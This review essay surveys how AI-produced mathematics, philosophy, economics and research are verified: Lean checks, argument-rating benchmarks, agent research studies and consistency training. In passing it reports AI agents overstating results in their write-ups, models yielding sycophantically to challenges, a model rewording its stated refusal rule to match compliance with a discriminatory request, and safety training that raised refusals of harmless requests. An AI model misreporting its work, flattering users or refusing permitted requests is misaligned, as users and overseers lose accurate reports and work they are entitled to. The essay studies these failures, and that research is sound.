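No referee could read the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, but specialists confirmed the result in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof by going through four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof appeared.

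| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two separate tools matched the theorem to a copy of the statement that imports only Mathlib |
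| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it |

Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof as long as standard set theory is sound, which largely addresses the worry about bugs in Lean. The checkers also worked on an exported file that cannot run commands, in case the source code contained something malicious.

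*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records similar checks at MIT. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker checked the entire proof in less than half an hour. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a product of the company that employs Alpöge, but this matters little because so many other people ran the same public programs and got the same results.

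Here too, the claim was broader than what was certified. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same assertion about a larger family of functions. The communities certified only the ordinary hypothesis. On 22 November, the Chinese science news site 科学网 reported in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) that the generalised version had not yet been through the same process. Sutherland's checks cover all five main theorems in the code, so the open question for the rest is whether each Lean statement expresses what number theorists mean.

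The proof also confirms October's result on the zeta function by a different method. If every nontrivial zero has a real part of exactly ½, none can have a real part above 7/8.

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't understand why. Terence Tao expects that they will take a long time to digest the proof. James Maynard of Oxford, who was inclined to believe the proof from the start, also said that its ideas would take time to understand. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, will consider an award only after the proof has been formally published, scrutinized for at least two years and generally accepted.

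On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft. Those reports could contain errors, so someone has to check them against the draft. Alpöge's proof was longer but far quicker to verify because a computer could check it.

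### The attempts that nobody sees

All these results went through some selection before outsiders saw them, so even perfect checking would not show how often the models fail. When OpenAI announced the ten results in August, Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

Two models can have similarly low error rates in their published proofs even if one is wrong three times as often in its drafts. Suppose one model writes 1,000 proofs, 300 of them wrong, and a filter removes 95% of the wrong ones. Of the 715 proofs then published, 15 (2.1%) are wrong. If another model writes 1,000 proofs, 100 of them wrong, and a weaker filter removes 80% of the wrong ones, 920 proofs are published, of which 20 (2.2%) are wrong. If the filter were Lean, no published theorem would be false, however bad the drafts were.

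The October release included the number of problems attempted. The 372 problems are about 9% of the 4,000, and those claimed as fully solved are about 6%. But these percentages don't show how often the model produced a wrong proof instead of reporting that it had none, which anyone planning to use it on a new problem needs to know.

In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers to avoid selecting only successes. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each one, and two stronger models then attempted those still unresolved. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. A new copy of the same model reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed.

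Some of the counterexamples relied on careless wording in the conjectures. One model refuted a conjecture in number theory with the trivial group, which has a single element. Another conjecture was refuted with a graph that has a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed those conjectures had probably meant to exclude such cases. Lean would accept these refutations if someone encoded the conjectures as written, so a formal check would not reveal that the model had missed the intended question.

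No expert verified the proposals, and models are unreliable judges of their own work, so the 84% is not a success rate. Measuring one would require specialists to referee all 125 proposals, including those the models' own review rejected.

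## Expert verdicts in fields without formal proof

In philosophy, AI safety strategy and much of economics and AI research, no program can check whether an argument is sound, so an expert has to judge it. Because experts disagree with one another, researchers need to know how closely experts agree before they can say how much worse a model's judgment is.

### Rating arguments by hand

The benchmark LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests how well models judge arguments on conceptual questions, in subjects including decision theory, philosophy and risks from advanced AI. Cooper and colleagues, who also built the ACCoRD consistency checks, collected 560 texts that each defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts gave these arguments 2,140 ratings. A model rates the same arguments, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

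The method assumes that people can agree about an objection even when they disagree about the conclusion. For example, philosophers still disagree about whether utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, is correct. But its supporters and critics can both see that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is irrelevant if the author defended the view only for finite cases.

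Raters score each argument from 0 to 1 in seven ways:

| Rating | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | How far the argument refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the argument says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing |
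| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | Its quality all things considered, starting from centrality × strength |

Suppose a text claims that X and Y each have a 50% chance of being true, independently, and that either one would make Z true. Z then has a 75% chance. If X were false, Z's chance would fall to 50%, a drop of one third, so an argument against X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the argument only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5. The product of centrality and strength is then 1/6, which matches the one-sixth fall in Z's chance, from 75% to 62.5%. An appeal to authority has no strength under the rubric, so "most philosophers reject this" scores zero unless the argument also includes their reasons.

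One text in the collection contains an argument that is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The objection that the first premise already contains an "ought" fails because the premise only reports what someone believes. Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better objection is that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

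### One main rater

Emery Cooper, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. The totals imply that fewer than half of the arguments have a second rater. LMCA therefore partly measures whether a model shares Cooper's views on what makes a good objection.

For example, raters scored an objection to one text's claim that poverty does not reduce people's freedom, only their ability to use it. According to the objection, if one person was born without legs and another had their legs removed at birth by their government, it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper gave the objection 0.35 overall. Three other raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and discussion did not resolve the difference. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that agreed with the other three would have lost marks.

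Such lasting disagreements seem to be uncommon. In their 2025 paper on an earlier release, Cooper and colleagues report that only three large disagreements remained after the raters of 52 arguments held discussions. Large disagreements had initially arisen most often because raters read a text differently or had different views on how much detail an objection needs. Raters also reached close agreement on the strength of one argument despite holding opposite views on its conclusion.

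Before the discussion, individual raters' ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127 on a combined measure of error. Those of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.169. This comparison favors the human raters, because their own ratings are part of the average. A fairer comparison uses 209 arguments that Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld both rated. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, and GPT-5's by 0.208.

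Double-checking brought Cooper's ratings of the 52 arguments closer to the final average, from 0.123 away to 0.077 away, so a single unchecked rating is a rather noisy standard. The raters were few, and most worked on the project together, so they may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

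### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

Epoch AI describes a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Even a perfect judge would not reach 100, because it would not reproduce the noise in the human ratings. Cooper and colleagues use the agreement between raters to estimate a ceiling of about 85. If the noise is unrelated to an argument's quality, a correlation of 0.85 means that quality explains 0.85², or about 72%, of the variation in the ratings, and noise explains the other 28%. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency, so adding 0.2 to all of a model's ratings would not change its score.

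The Conceptual Reasoning Index weights LMCA at 60%, ACCoRD at 20% and a decision theory test at 20%. Its estimated ceiling is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. The highest score Cooper and colleagues had recorded by 10 August 2026 was 73.6 ± 2.1, by Claude Opus 5. Models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since August, so the best score is probably higher now.

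The decision theory test has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations such as a model dealing with copies of itself or with someone who can reliably predict what it will do. These questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Another 130 questions ask about a model's attitudes and do not count towards the index. One example is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box containing $1,000. Philosophers disagree about whether to take both boxes.

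Guessing would get 40% of the scored questions right, according to Epoch AI, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%. This part of the index therefore barely separates the best models now, and it raises their totals. If Opus 5 had full marks on it, the weighted average of its other two scores would be 67, against a ceiling of about 89. The best models reason almost perfectly about decision problems with a known answer, but were well below the ceiling at judging informal arguments. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027.

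### Training a model to judge arguments

A model could do fairly well on LMCA without following the arguments, because writing style alone is a useful clue. Most of the model-written arguments are weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are nearly always strong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a relevant experiment, in which the researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, on a few hundred expert ratings and tested it on arguments it had not seen.

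The model rated each argument with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Training moved these probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones.

The researchers scored the model on pairs of objections to the same text. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the difference between the two expert ratings. For example, the error is 0.7 if the model prefers an objection rated 0.2 to one rated 0.9, but close to zero if the two ratings are nearly equal.

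Training reduced the average error in all five splits of the data into training and test sets, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 when the researchers trained the model four times as long on fewer arguments.

Most of the improvement came from spotting bad arguments. One test set had 58 model-written arguments that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% at 0.9 or higher. It rated only 10% of 42 equally bad arguments written by people that high. After training, it rated none of the 100 arguments that high.

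The untrained model may have mistaken fluent writing for good reasoning. However, LMCA selected some of its model-written arguments because model judges rated them highly or disagreed about them, which probably exaggerates the difference. The improvement remained when the researchers reworded the arguments, so the model had not just memorised phrases. In Mandarin translation, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on two of the five test sets, though longer training seemed to fix this.

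The experiment shows that a small number of expert ratings can make a model agree with those experts much more closely. It can't show whether the model learned to recognise good arguments or just the raters' preferences, because the same people's ratings were used for both training and testing. Testing the model against ratings from philosophers outside the project would help distinguish the two.

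Reasoning text may also have become more useful for judging arguments. In the 2025 tests, extended reasoning made little difference to how well models did this, and it slightly worsened Claude Sonnet 4's score. Cooper and colleagues suspected that training on mathematics and programming did not carry over to philosophy. But in a small test for the judge experiment, reasoning cut Opus 4.8's error from 0.065 to 0.050.

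### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers often test a definition by looking for a case it gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had models do this repeatedly. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample to a definition, then another copy repaired the definition for the next round. The definitions covered 20 concepts, including "friend", "sandwich" and "to lie".

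One chain began by defining a game as an activity done for fun. The model's counterexample was a professional poker player who finds the work stressful and doesn't enjoy it. Everyone accepted this, since poker is still a game. Another definition required a neighbour to live close by. The counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away, but two miles may count as close in the countryside, and everyone rejected it.

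Two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had produced. On average they accepted 32%, while Opus 4.5, acting as judge, accepted 60% of them.

Opus agreed with individual people 64% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 68% of the time. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If one judge accepts 60% of the cases at random and another accepts 32%, they will agree on 0.60 × 0.32 + 0.40 × 0.68, or about 46%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement possible beyond chance, which here gives (0.64 − 0.46)/(1 − 0.46), or about 0.33. Pairs of people averaged 0.27. So Opus was about as good as another person at predicting which counterexamples someone would prefer, but its standard for accepting them was much lower.

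Individual people agreed with Opus 90% of the time when it rejected a counterexample, but only 47% of the time when it accepted one, which is not much above the 32% of all counterexamples that they accepted.

Opus also gave different kinds of reasons from the people, who mostly gave short intuitive verdicts and expressed doubt more often. Opus counted children's make-believe without rules as a game, citing how developmental psychologists and game theorists use the word. Four of the five people said it was not a game. This appeal to authority would get no credit under LMCA's rubric, although it is more relevant to a question about what a word means than to most philosophical questions.

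In chains of 50 rounds of the game that mixed three older models, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, but its accuracy, as rated by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that Opus considered valid fell from 48% to 9%. Some decline is expected, because a better definition has fewer mistakes to find. But an invalid counterexample also makes the next copy fix a fault that doesn't exist, which may be why the definitions turned into lists of special cases.

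Opus 4.5 also went back and forth in its own ten-round chains. About four times in each chain, it added or dropped the requirement that an expert must understand principles and not merely know facts. Showing the models the earlier rounds did not raise the share of valid counterexamples. Human philosophers have improved their definitions over decades, but Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same number of rounds, so it is unclear whether philosophers would have done better in a short game.

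### Checking proofs in economics

Economists could in principle translate some of their proofs into Lean, but journals normally rely on referees to check them. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026), an economist at Emory University, asked models to check results in four published papers. Each paper contained an error that Toda had helped to find or correct. The table gives each model's first verdict.

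| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | Sound | Correct | Correct result, with some gaps in rigour |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | Sound | Essentially correct | Found the error |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | Accepted the claim | Rejected the claim | Rejected the claim |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | Sound | Correct | Found the gap |

The paper by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, is about when asset bubbles must exist. In the proof, Tirole claimed that as one quantity shrinks to zero, the interest rate must settle at a certain level. He overlooked the possibility that the interest rate rises without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to nothing. The error went uncorrected for about 40 years.

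No model found the flawed step unaided. When Toda questioned it, ChatGPT conceded that the step was unjustified, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude conceded after a few challenges but could not construct a valid counterexample. Gemini kept defending the step with new, incorrect arguments until Toda uploaded the published correction.

According to the abstract, no model located a true error without substantial guidance. That is true for Tirole's paper but understates ChatGPT's performance elsewhere. Asked only to check a proof in Kocherlakota's paper, ChatGPT found the false step, which assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample because it swings between −1 and 1 forever while its steps shrink toward zero. ChatGPT gave a similar counterexample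 and then proved the original result in a way that Toda considered more elegant than the published correction.

That correction appeared in 2023, so it might have been in ChatGPT's training data. The correction to Tirole's paper appeared in a journal only in May 2026, the month of the experiment, though a draft had been online since July 2025. ChatGPT's counterexample differed from the published one, and Toda had turned off web search and memory, so the model probably constructed its own.

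Toda ran no control conversations with false objections. Li and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions that models sometimes abandon correct answers when users challenge them without giving a reason, so a model that agrees with a true objection may simply be agreeing with the user. ChatGPT's counterexample is much better evidence, because it went beyond what Toda had said. Toda also tested no sound papers, so the study does not measure how often ChatGPT reports nonexistent errors.

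Toda concludes that a competent person with a frontier model would probably do better than a typical referee, since few referees in economics seem to read the proofs. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Toda already knew where each error was. An ordinary referee who received ChatGPT's first answer about Tirole's paper would have had no reason to question the step containing the error.

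The dispute over Miao and Wang's paper was about whether their model produces a "rational bubble" in the standard sense. Claude and ChatGPT correctly answered that it doesn't, though Toda's question had explained the standard definition. A formal proof could show that a result follows from Miao and Wang's definition of a bubble, but economists would still have to decide whether that definition is the right one.

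### Research by AI agents

Empirical AI research also requires decisions about which experiments to run and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The first question was how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The second was how to detect new data that differ from the data a model was designed for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on specialised chips for its experiments.

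The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed nearly all the technical faults. The researchers who wrote the original papers then refereed the resulting papers on a conference scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), giving one a 2 and the other a 1.

One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would help. The referee, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example". The agent's own AI reviewer had also objected that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a general claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a similar mistake in its Putnam solution when it ruled out infinitely many cases after trying one, and a new copy of the model recognised the error.

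The agents rarely changed their approach in response to criticism, and instead narrowed their claims and added caveats. Their AI reviewer did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it found many of the faults that the human referees later raised. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

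The agents also gave up on ideas too soon. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software had nearly all the same problems.

The study covered only two papers, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would fail on other questions. The referees also knew that AI had written the papers, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and co-wrote the study. Even under blind review, two committees at the AI conference NeurIPS disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the submissions they both reviewed. But scores of 1 and 2 are far from the borderline, and the agents had also judged their own papers below the standard for acceptance.

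*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempts by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of that method's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents' write-ups overstated these results.

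Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented data. The agents often dropped an attractive claim when an experiment failed to support it. But the agent that concluded no internal signal would help also overstated its findings, even though it had reported its experiments honestly. Checking the numbers in an AI-written paper is therefore not enough, because the conclusion may not follow from them.

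A report by the evaluation organisation METR, covering February and March 2026, had already found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts" (quoted by Cooper and colleagues). It also found them exceptionally strong on problems where they could easily try many approaches and check their progress. This fits the later results, in which agents did the engineering well but chose their research directions badly.

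METR's finding may no longer describe the best models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November, concludes that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newer models still fall short on some professional work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's own tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design, in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% on the marking rubric. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the standard for Epoch's employees either.

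### Similarities to and differences from mathematics

Model judges can be too lenient in both philosophy and mathematics. In the Counterexample Game, Opus 4.5 accepted 47% of the cases that individual people rejected and rejected 13% of those they accepted. GPT-5.2 Pro's figures for proofs in QEDBench were similar, at 38% and about 9%. The comparison is rough because the first pair of figures is based on individual opinions and the second on verdicts that experts agreed on together. Leniency is fairly easy to correct, for instance by training on expert ratings or requiring a higher score, but a stricter standard would not help a judge that ranks a bad argument above a good one.

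Models in both fields also tend to overlook problems in the step that matters most. ChatGPT's solution to First Proof's Problem 3 relied on a lemma it hadn't proved, and every model that checked Tirole's paper accepted the one step that fails. The rest of each argument was mostly sound, which makes such faults hard to notice. False citations were common in the AI-written proofs but were not among the main complaints about the two AI research papers, whose original authors praised the literature reviews.

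Repeated attempts are more useful in mathematics, because Lean can check each proof and reject the bad ones. Philosophical definitions have no equivalent check, and a lenient model judge is a poor substitute. Empirical research is in between. An experiment can show that a method failed, but not whether the question was worth asking or which method an agent should try next.

Experts' verdicts also carry less weight when the experts disagree. A mathematician can usually point to the missing step, and a colleague can check whether it is missing. The LMCA raters settled most of their disagreements similarly, by pointing out a reading someone had overlooked, but some disputes stemmed from conflicting intuitions. The raters in the Counterexample Game judged the cases without discussing them. If they had discussed them, they might have agreed more often, and the results would then have shown more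 clearly how many of Opus's verdicts were mistakes.

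## Attempts to make models more consistent

More reasoning made some models more consistent on reworded questions and others less so. Researchers can also target consistency directly by training a model to make its answers agree, adjusting its answers afterwards, or having models check one another's work. Removing contradictions is easier than making answers more accurate, and a method that does one may not do the other.

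### Rewarding agreement

Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. In their position paper, Pres and colleagues propose also scoring groups of answers. The model answers related inputs separately, and a consistency function φ then scores all the inputs and answers together. For a simple rule, φ is 0 if the answers obey it and −1 if they break it. To reduce sycophancy, for example, φ would be −1 if the answer changed with the user's opinion.

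There are several ways to use this score in training. If L measures how well the model does on its usual training task, the options include:

- **An added term:** training maximises L + λ × (the average of φ), where λ sets how much consistency counts.
- **A constraint:** training maximises L, but only among versions of the model that obey the rule.
- **A projection:** training looks for the consistent set of answers closest to what the model already says, and moves the model towards it.

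All three options keep L, because a model can easily be consistent without being right. Suppose a test contains yes/no questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, gives matching answers to 68% of the pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always answers "no" gives matching answers to every pair but is right only half the time. Training that rewarded only matching answers would favour the second model, and would equally reward a model that answered "I don't know" to everything.

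Pres and colleagues suggest two safeguards against this hazard. Developers can train for consistency alongside the usual rewards for helpful and specific answers, or add consistency training at the end and penalise the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. They also warn that consistency could make a model too rigid for tasks that depend on context, and cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training made sycophancy worse.

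### When agreement raises accuracy

Rewarding agreement can improve accuracy if a model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose training makes a model always give the answer it used to give most often. Its accuracy rises to 100% on questions it got right 70% of the time, but falls to 0% on questions it got right 30% of the time if it gave one particular wrong answer the rest of the time. If seven in ten questions are of the first kind and the rest are of the second, overall accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. If only three in ten are of the first kind, it falls from 42% to 30%.

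Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, trained a model to give the same answer in different languages. They had the model translate 1,000 English school mathematics questions, supplied without answers, into other languages and answer each question 32 times per language. The reward for an answer was the logarithm of its share of all the answers to that question across the languages. If 75% of the answers were 18 and 25% were 20, the reward would be ln 0.75 = −0.29 for 18 and ln 0.25 = −1.39 for 20, so training would make 18 more common.

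The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024, on other school mathematics problems that people had translated. Average accuracy rose from 33.1% to 40.9% for the smallest model, from 44.2% to 59.3% for the middle one and from 55.2% to 76.9% for the largest. The largest model's accuracy in Russian rose from 44.0% to 88.4%. A few scores fell slightly. The middle model's accuracy in Swahili, for example, fell from 19.8% to 17.6%, a difference of only five or six problems out of the 250 in each language.

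Consistency and accuracy therefore rose together here, but rewarding agreement was not the only way to get such a gain. Another method trained the largest model on worked English examples and reached 75.6%, though its reasoning texts were about three times as long. The agreement method also suits school mathematics particularly well, because each answer is a single number and the models already solved many of the problems in English.

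### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used consistency to produce training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), labels a collection of claims as true or false without any human marking, and then trains the model on those labels. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

U = α × P − I

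P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to the labels. P is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as "this calculation is correct". I is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between P and I.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so the method can't try them all. It starts with eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, which helps it recover from a bad start.

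Wen and colleagues then compared the results with an answer key. When they trained Llama 3 models to recognise correct mathematics solutions and common misconceptions, ICM's labels worked about as well as correct ones. Its labels worked better than crowdworkers' labels for judging which of two replies was more helpful and harmless. Given pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the method identified the man's post 80% of the time, compared with an estimated 60% for people.

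The researchers also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the assistant did as well as a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

Predictability alone would have encouraged the method to give everything the same label, much like answering "no" to everything, because identical labels are easy to predict from one another. The penalty for contradictions guards against this. A rule that two different answers cannot both be true prevents the method from labelling everything true but, taken literally, would still allow it to label everything false. The accuracy results show that this did not happen in these tests, and anyone can check for it by counting the labels.

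Errors are harder to notice when the labels are consistent with each other but describe the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance at predicting this reader's choices, because nothing in the unlabelled poems revealed the preference. The model may have applied a coherent idea of what makes a good poem that differed from the reader's.

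*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. A large model can fit a small set of correct labels in many ways, most of which would fail on new cases. Favouring answers to which the original model assigns a high probability as a set narrows down these ways. On this account, the method draws on what the model learned from its original training text, which would explain why it succeeds with familiar ideas such as correct arithmetic and fails with an arbitrary taste in poems.

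### Matching stated rules to behavior

A model's description of its own behavior can also be inconsistent with what it does. For example, it may describe itself as refusing a kind of request that it actually fulfils. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when the two match. Training can change the description, the behavior or both.

Their simplest test used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to produce realistic sequences of flips for all the coins, but gave it the actual chances for only 50. For 40 of the others, Self-CTRL rewarded the model for stating a chance that matched its own flips. If the model had produced 70 heads in 100 flips, the reward would be highest if it stated 70%.

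The last ten coins tested whether the skill carried over. The fit between the stated chances and the model's own flips, measured by R² (where 1 is a perfect match), rose from 0.24 to 0.64. The fit between the stated chances and the coins' true chances reached 0.63, close to the 0.69 of a model that had learned the true chances of the other 90 coins directly. The model's flips already reflected the true chances, so making its stated chances more consistent with the flips also made them more accurate.

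Another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, was about refusals. The model wrote a short rule for how it handles a category of request, such as those involving hate speech, and separately answered a request from that category. A jury of copies of the model, each told to follow a different ethical theory, then judged whether the answer obeyed the rule.

Training the rules made them much better at predicting the model's behavior. For each rule, Google's Gemini wrote requests that the model should refuse if the rule was accurate. The model refused 36% of these before training and 92% afterwards. Training the behavior instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 1% to 10%.

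General knowledge did not improve, with accuracy on 200 MMLU questions staying within about two points of the original 62%. Agreement with the rules may not have caused the change in behavior, because training on verdicts the jury gave without seeing a rule did slightly better on Gemini's requests than training the behavior to match the rules.

When the researchers rewarded consistency with too few restrictions, models often gave the rule "be safe" for every situation, which is compatible with almost any answer. A model that claimed to refuse everything and did so would also be consistent. The researchers used several safeguards against these outcomes:

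- The prompt asks what the model will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions.
- The jurors' conflicting ethical theories should make them disagree about a vague rule, which lowers its score.
- When training changes the behavior, an extra penalty applies to refusals that the rule does not call for.
- Further training on ordinary instructions keeps the model answering requests.

These safeguards prevented the model from refusing everything, but they did not stop it from writing rules that permitted bad behavior. In one example, a user asked the model to read university applications and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The model's original rule prohibited promoting discrimination, yet the model offered to help, so its consistency score was 0. After training on the rules, the model still complied, but its rule now prohibited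 only things like recipes for explosives and instructions for suicide, so the score rose to 1. The behavior did not improve, but the new rule describes it more accurately, which could help someone auditing the model.

The method also needs requests that test both sides of a rule. Pres and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-8B, refused so rarely that the parts of its rules about refusing went untested. As a result, a vague rule could score as well as a precise one.

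### Judges that apply many rules

Developers often use a model judge to check whether another model's replies follow a long list of rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient when they see the whole list than when they see one rule at a time. In one case, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the reply said to "try it for a few weeks". When Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that the reply broke that rule, but it found no violation when it saw the full list.

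A reply that breaks any rule on a list fails the list as a whole. If a judge finds no broken rule but is unsure about one, it should be unsure about the whole list too. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judges broke this logic in roughly 10% to 30% of cases with two rules and 40% to 80% with all 57. When a judge had to give a verdict on each rule before an overall one, the verdicts within that answer almost always agreed. The conflict appeared only when the researchers compared those verdicts with verdicts from separate sessions.

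Requiring the six judges to go through the rules one by one made three more consistent and two less consistent. Training worked better. The researchers rewarded Gemma-4-31B when its overall verdict matched the one implied by the original model's separate verdicts on each rule. On new conversations, its rate of inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.

Liao and colleagues checked whether the trained judge had become consistent through obvious shortcuts. It still used all three verdicts ("yes", "no" and "unsure") rather than always giving the same one. It changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on individual rules, compared with 36.4% of its overall verdicts, so it had not become consistent by excusing rule violations.

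Nobody knows whether the judge became more accurate, because the 500 conversations have no answer key. It may have become less accurate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies on each rule, and the errors are independent, 57 separate checks will flag 44% of acceptable replies at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). Training the overall verdict to match them would then make it too strict. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that developers could just as validly train the individual verdicts to match the overall one.

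In another experiment, an automated process rewrote the rules to make them less ambiguous, while the judge stayed the same. The two best versions added instructions about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. These versions removed the inconsistency in 17.8% and 21.4% of the conversations and introduced it in 4.0%. This suggests that some of the original conflicts came from the rules rather than the judge's reasoning.

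### Correcting forecasts afterwards

Paleka and colleagues tried to make forecasts consistent without any training. Their ArbitrageForecaster prompts a model with the original question and some logically related ones, then calculates the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from the model's forecasts. This calculation also produces a set of consistent prices, and the price for the original question is returned as the corrected forecast.

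The corrected forecasts can still conflict. Suppose a model gives 50% for a question, 60% for a rewording of it and 70% for a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first forecast using the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second using the third gives about 65%, so the two are still 10 points apart. Correcting the corrected forecasts again can bring them closer, but each repetition multiplies the number of calls to the model.

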